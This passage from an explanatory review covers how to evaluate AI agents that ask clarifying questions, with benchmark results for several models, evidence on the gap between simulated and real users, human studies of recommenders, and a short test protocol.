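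Many relevant facts have a "twin", a fact of the same form about another object that leaves the best plan unchanged. For instance, vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, but the same plan is best whether or not this is true. An agent that asks about everything will learn relevant facts and twins at the same rate, while one that works out what its plan depends on should learn more of the relevant facts than of the twins. Of the benchmark's 235 hidden facts, 95 are twins.

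The table shows averages for the four models that Tang and colleagues tested. The last two columns give the share of each kind of fact that the model had learned before submitting its first plan.

| Model | Questions | Loss, first plan | Loss if told every fact | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
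| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

The models could plan fairly well once they had the facts. When they had to ask for them, 58% to 98% of their first plans were unworkable, compared with 5% to 28% when they knew everything from the start. Even GPT-6.1 Sol missed about half of the relevant facts, and it learned them only slightly more often than the twins. Its problem on 17 of the larger tasks was choosing questions rather than asking too few, since it asked more there (11.2 on average) but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

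If the operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after revisions, because an agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong. Tang and colleagues therefore judge how well an agent asks questions by its first plan alone.

The shares of facts learned are a cruder measure than the loss because a fact with a regret of 0.003 counts as much as one with a regret of 0.8. The regret also doesn't account for how likely a fact is to be true. Only 9% of the hidden facts change what the plan should aim for. Most of the others describe the situation, such as a broken-down truck, so Ask2Decide tests finding relevant facts more than learning someone's tastes.

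### Simulated users

Most results on preference elicitation come from simulated users, because a tester can look up their true utility functions and run thousands of conversations. But the simulator and the agent may share assumptions. Ryu and colleagues' simulated users, for example, choose films according to the same kind of response model that the recommender uses to interpret their choices. This keeps the dialogues consistent, but it makes the recommender look better than it might with people.

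Suppose an agent assumes that each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, so it asks an important question three times and takes the majority answer. In a test with simulated users who make errors this way, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if one user in ten misunderstands the question and gives the same wrong answer every time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, which a test that simulates only independent errors would not reveal.

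The tester should therefore change the rule by which users answer while keeping the agent the same. Some users could make mistakes at a constant rate, confuse close options, or repeat a misunderstanding. Others could care about a feature that the agent doesn't know about, or leave early. The tester can also usefully draw users from a different population than the one the agent's initial belief is based on. Wilde and colleagues' agent assumed that 85% of answers were right regardless of the question. Their simulated users made more mistakes on close comparisons, but the agent still learned quickly. Vayanos and colleagues also tested their robust method with users who didn't fit its assumptions, and found that its worst results got only slightly worse.

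Language models can simulate users in conversation, but they tend to be too helpful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested one agent on the same 165 customer-service tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers were politer, complained less and gave more details at once. If a user volunteers the answers, the test can't show whether the agent would have asked the right questions.

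Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent completed 31% of the hardest tasks with American participants but none with simulated users. On tasks that it completed 60% of the time in simulation, its success rate with people was 39%. The average gap between simulated and real results was 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 12 for speakers of Standard American English. When only the model playing the user changed, the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%, so a tester should use several models. But these models may all share the same faults, so agreement among them can't replace a check with people.

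Making a simulated operator reply more like a person may not bring the agent's results closer to those it gets with people. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated operator's replies. Tang and colleagues used these sessions to build the operator for their main tests, and it left out the fact 48% of the time. First plans were unworkable 33% of the time with people and 48% of the time with the ordinary operator. In a separate comparison on 24 tasks, the new operator led to 16 unworkable first plans and the ordinary one to 14, so if anything the new operator moved this result further from the human result, though the difference of two tasks may be chance.

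Testers can assess the measures used to evaluate user simulators by adding known faults to a simulator and seeing which ones the measures detect. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) added ten faults, such as simulated users who approve broken work or reveal all their requirements at the start. Three published sets of measures each detected only five or six. A new set, which covers how simulators rank agents, how users behave as a group and whether each user keeps their own goals, detected all ten. They developed it after seeing what the older measures missed, so it may do less well on other faults.

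### Tests with people

Researchers can't observe a person's utility function directly, so they usually ask participants to rate or compare the results. In *Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems*, Tran, Li and colleagues (2026) had 12 people try a car recommender that asked zero, one or two follow-up questions before showing a list. Nine people ranked the list shown after two questions best, and ten ranked the list shown after no questions worst.

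If the three lists had been equally good, the chance that at least nine people would rank that one best would be only about 0.4%, so even this small sample is decent evidence that the questions helped. The share of people who would agree is still very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 95%. Nobody tried three questions, so the result can't show that two are enough. People ranked the lists by quality, so their rankings don't show whether the second question was worth the effort.

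The study also does not show that the recommender picked good questions. The recommender asks about whichever feature varies most among the remaining cars, whether or not the buyer cares about it. In tests with simulated shoppers who made short requests, this rule raised the share of questions that sought new information from 60% to 95%, with little clear benefit to the recommendations. The share of suitable cars among the top nine rose only from 88% to 90% with one ranking method and from 85% to 89% with another, which is within the variation between runs.

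*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct test of how to choose questions. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared policies for giving scarce intensive-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The 25 policies differed in outcomes such as life-years saved and survival rates by age. Each participant answered ten questions chosen by Vayanos and colleagues' robust method and ten chosen at random, in either order, with unrelated puzzles in between. The program then made one recommendation from each set of answers, and the participant chose between them.

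Of the 193 participants in the analysis, 94 preferred the recommendation from the robust questions, 61 preferred the one from random questions, and 38 were indifferent. Johnston and colleagues describe this as a 21% advantage, which is the difference of 33 people divided by the 155 who had a preference. Of those 155, 61% preferred the robust recommendation (95% confidence interval: 53% to 68%).

Because each person judged both methods, differences between people can't explain the result. But the final choice may be a mistake, since the whole session, including 21 comparisons between policies with 14 figures each, took participants 6.5 minutes on average. If one final choice in five didn't match the person's true preference, the true share would be about 68%. The choice also doesn't show how much better the preferred policy was, or whether either policy was close to the person's favourite.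 About half of the participants worked in healthcare, and the others had to imagine that they did.

Random questions are also an easy baseline to beat, and the difference between two better methods will usually be smaller. Reliably detecting even a 61% to 39% split takes about 160 people with a preference. A study with 12 such people would detect it only about one time in ten.

### A short test protocol

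1. Write down the options and how good each one is for each simulated user. Include some questions that sound important but can't change the choice.
2. Give the agent all the facts and measure its loss. If the loss is still high, the problem isn't the questions. Then measure the loss with no questions and with random ones.
3. After every answer, record the remaining uncertainty, the accuracy of predictions about new choices between realistic options, the expected loss, the true loss, and the utility of anything shown. Keep asking for a few questions after the agent would have stopped.
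4. Repeat the test with users who break the agent's assumptions about answers and tastes. If a language model plays the users, try several models and plant a few faults to see whether the measures catch them.
5. Have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard cases. Let each person choose between recommendations from two methods without knowing which is which, and ask how much better the preferred one is. Record the time they spent, and count those who gave up.
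6. Choose the main measure and the number of participants before starting.

The measurements from step 3 can then help to locate a fault:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty falls but the true loss stays flat | The questions can't change the choice, or the agent needs several answers together |
| The true loss is near zero but questions continue | The agent is asking for proof, or about details that don't matter |
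| The expected loss falls but the true loss doesn't | The agent's belief or its model of answers is wrong |
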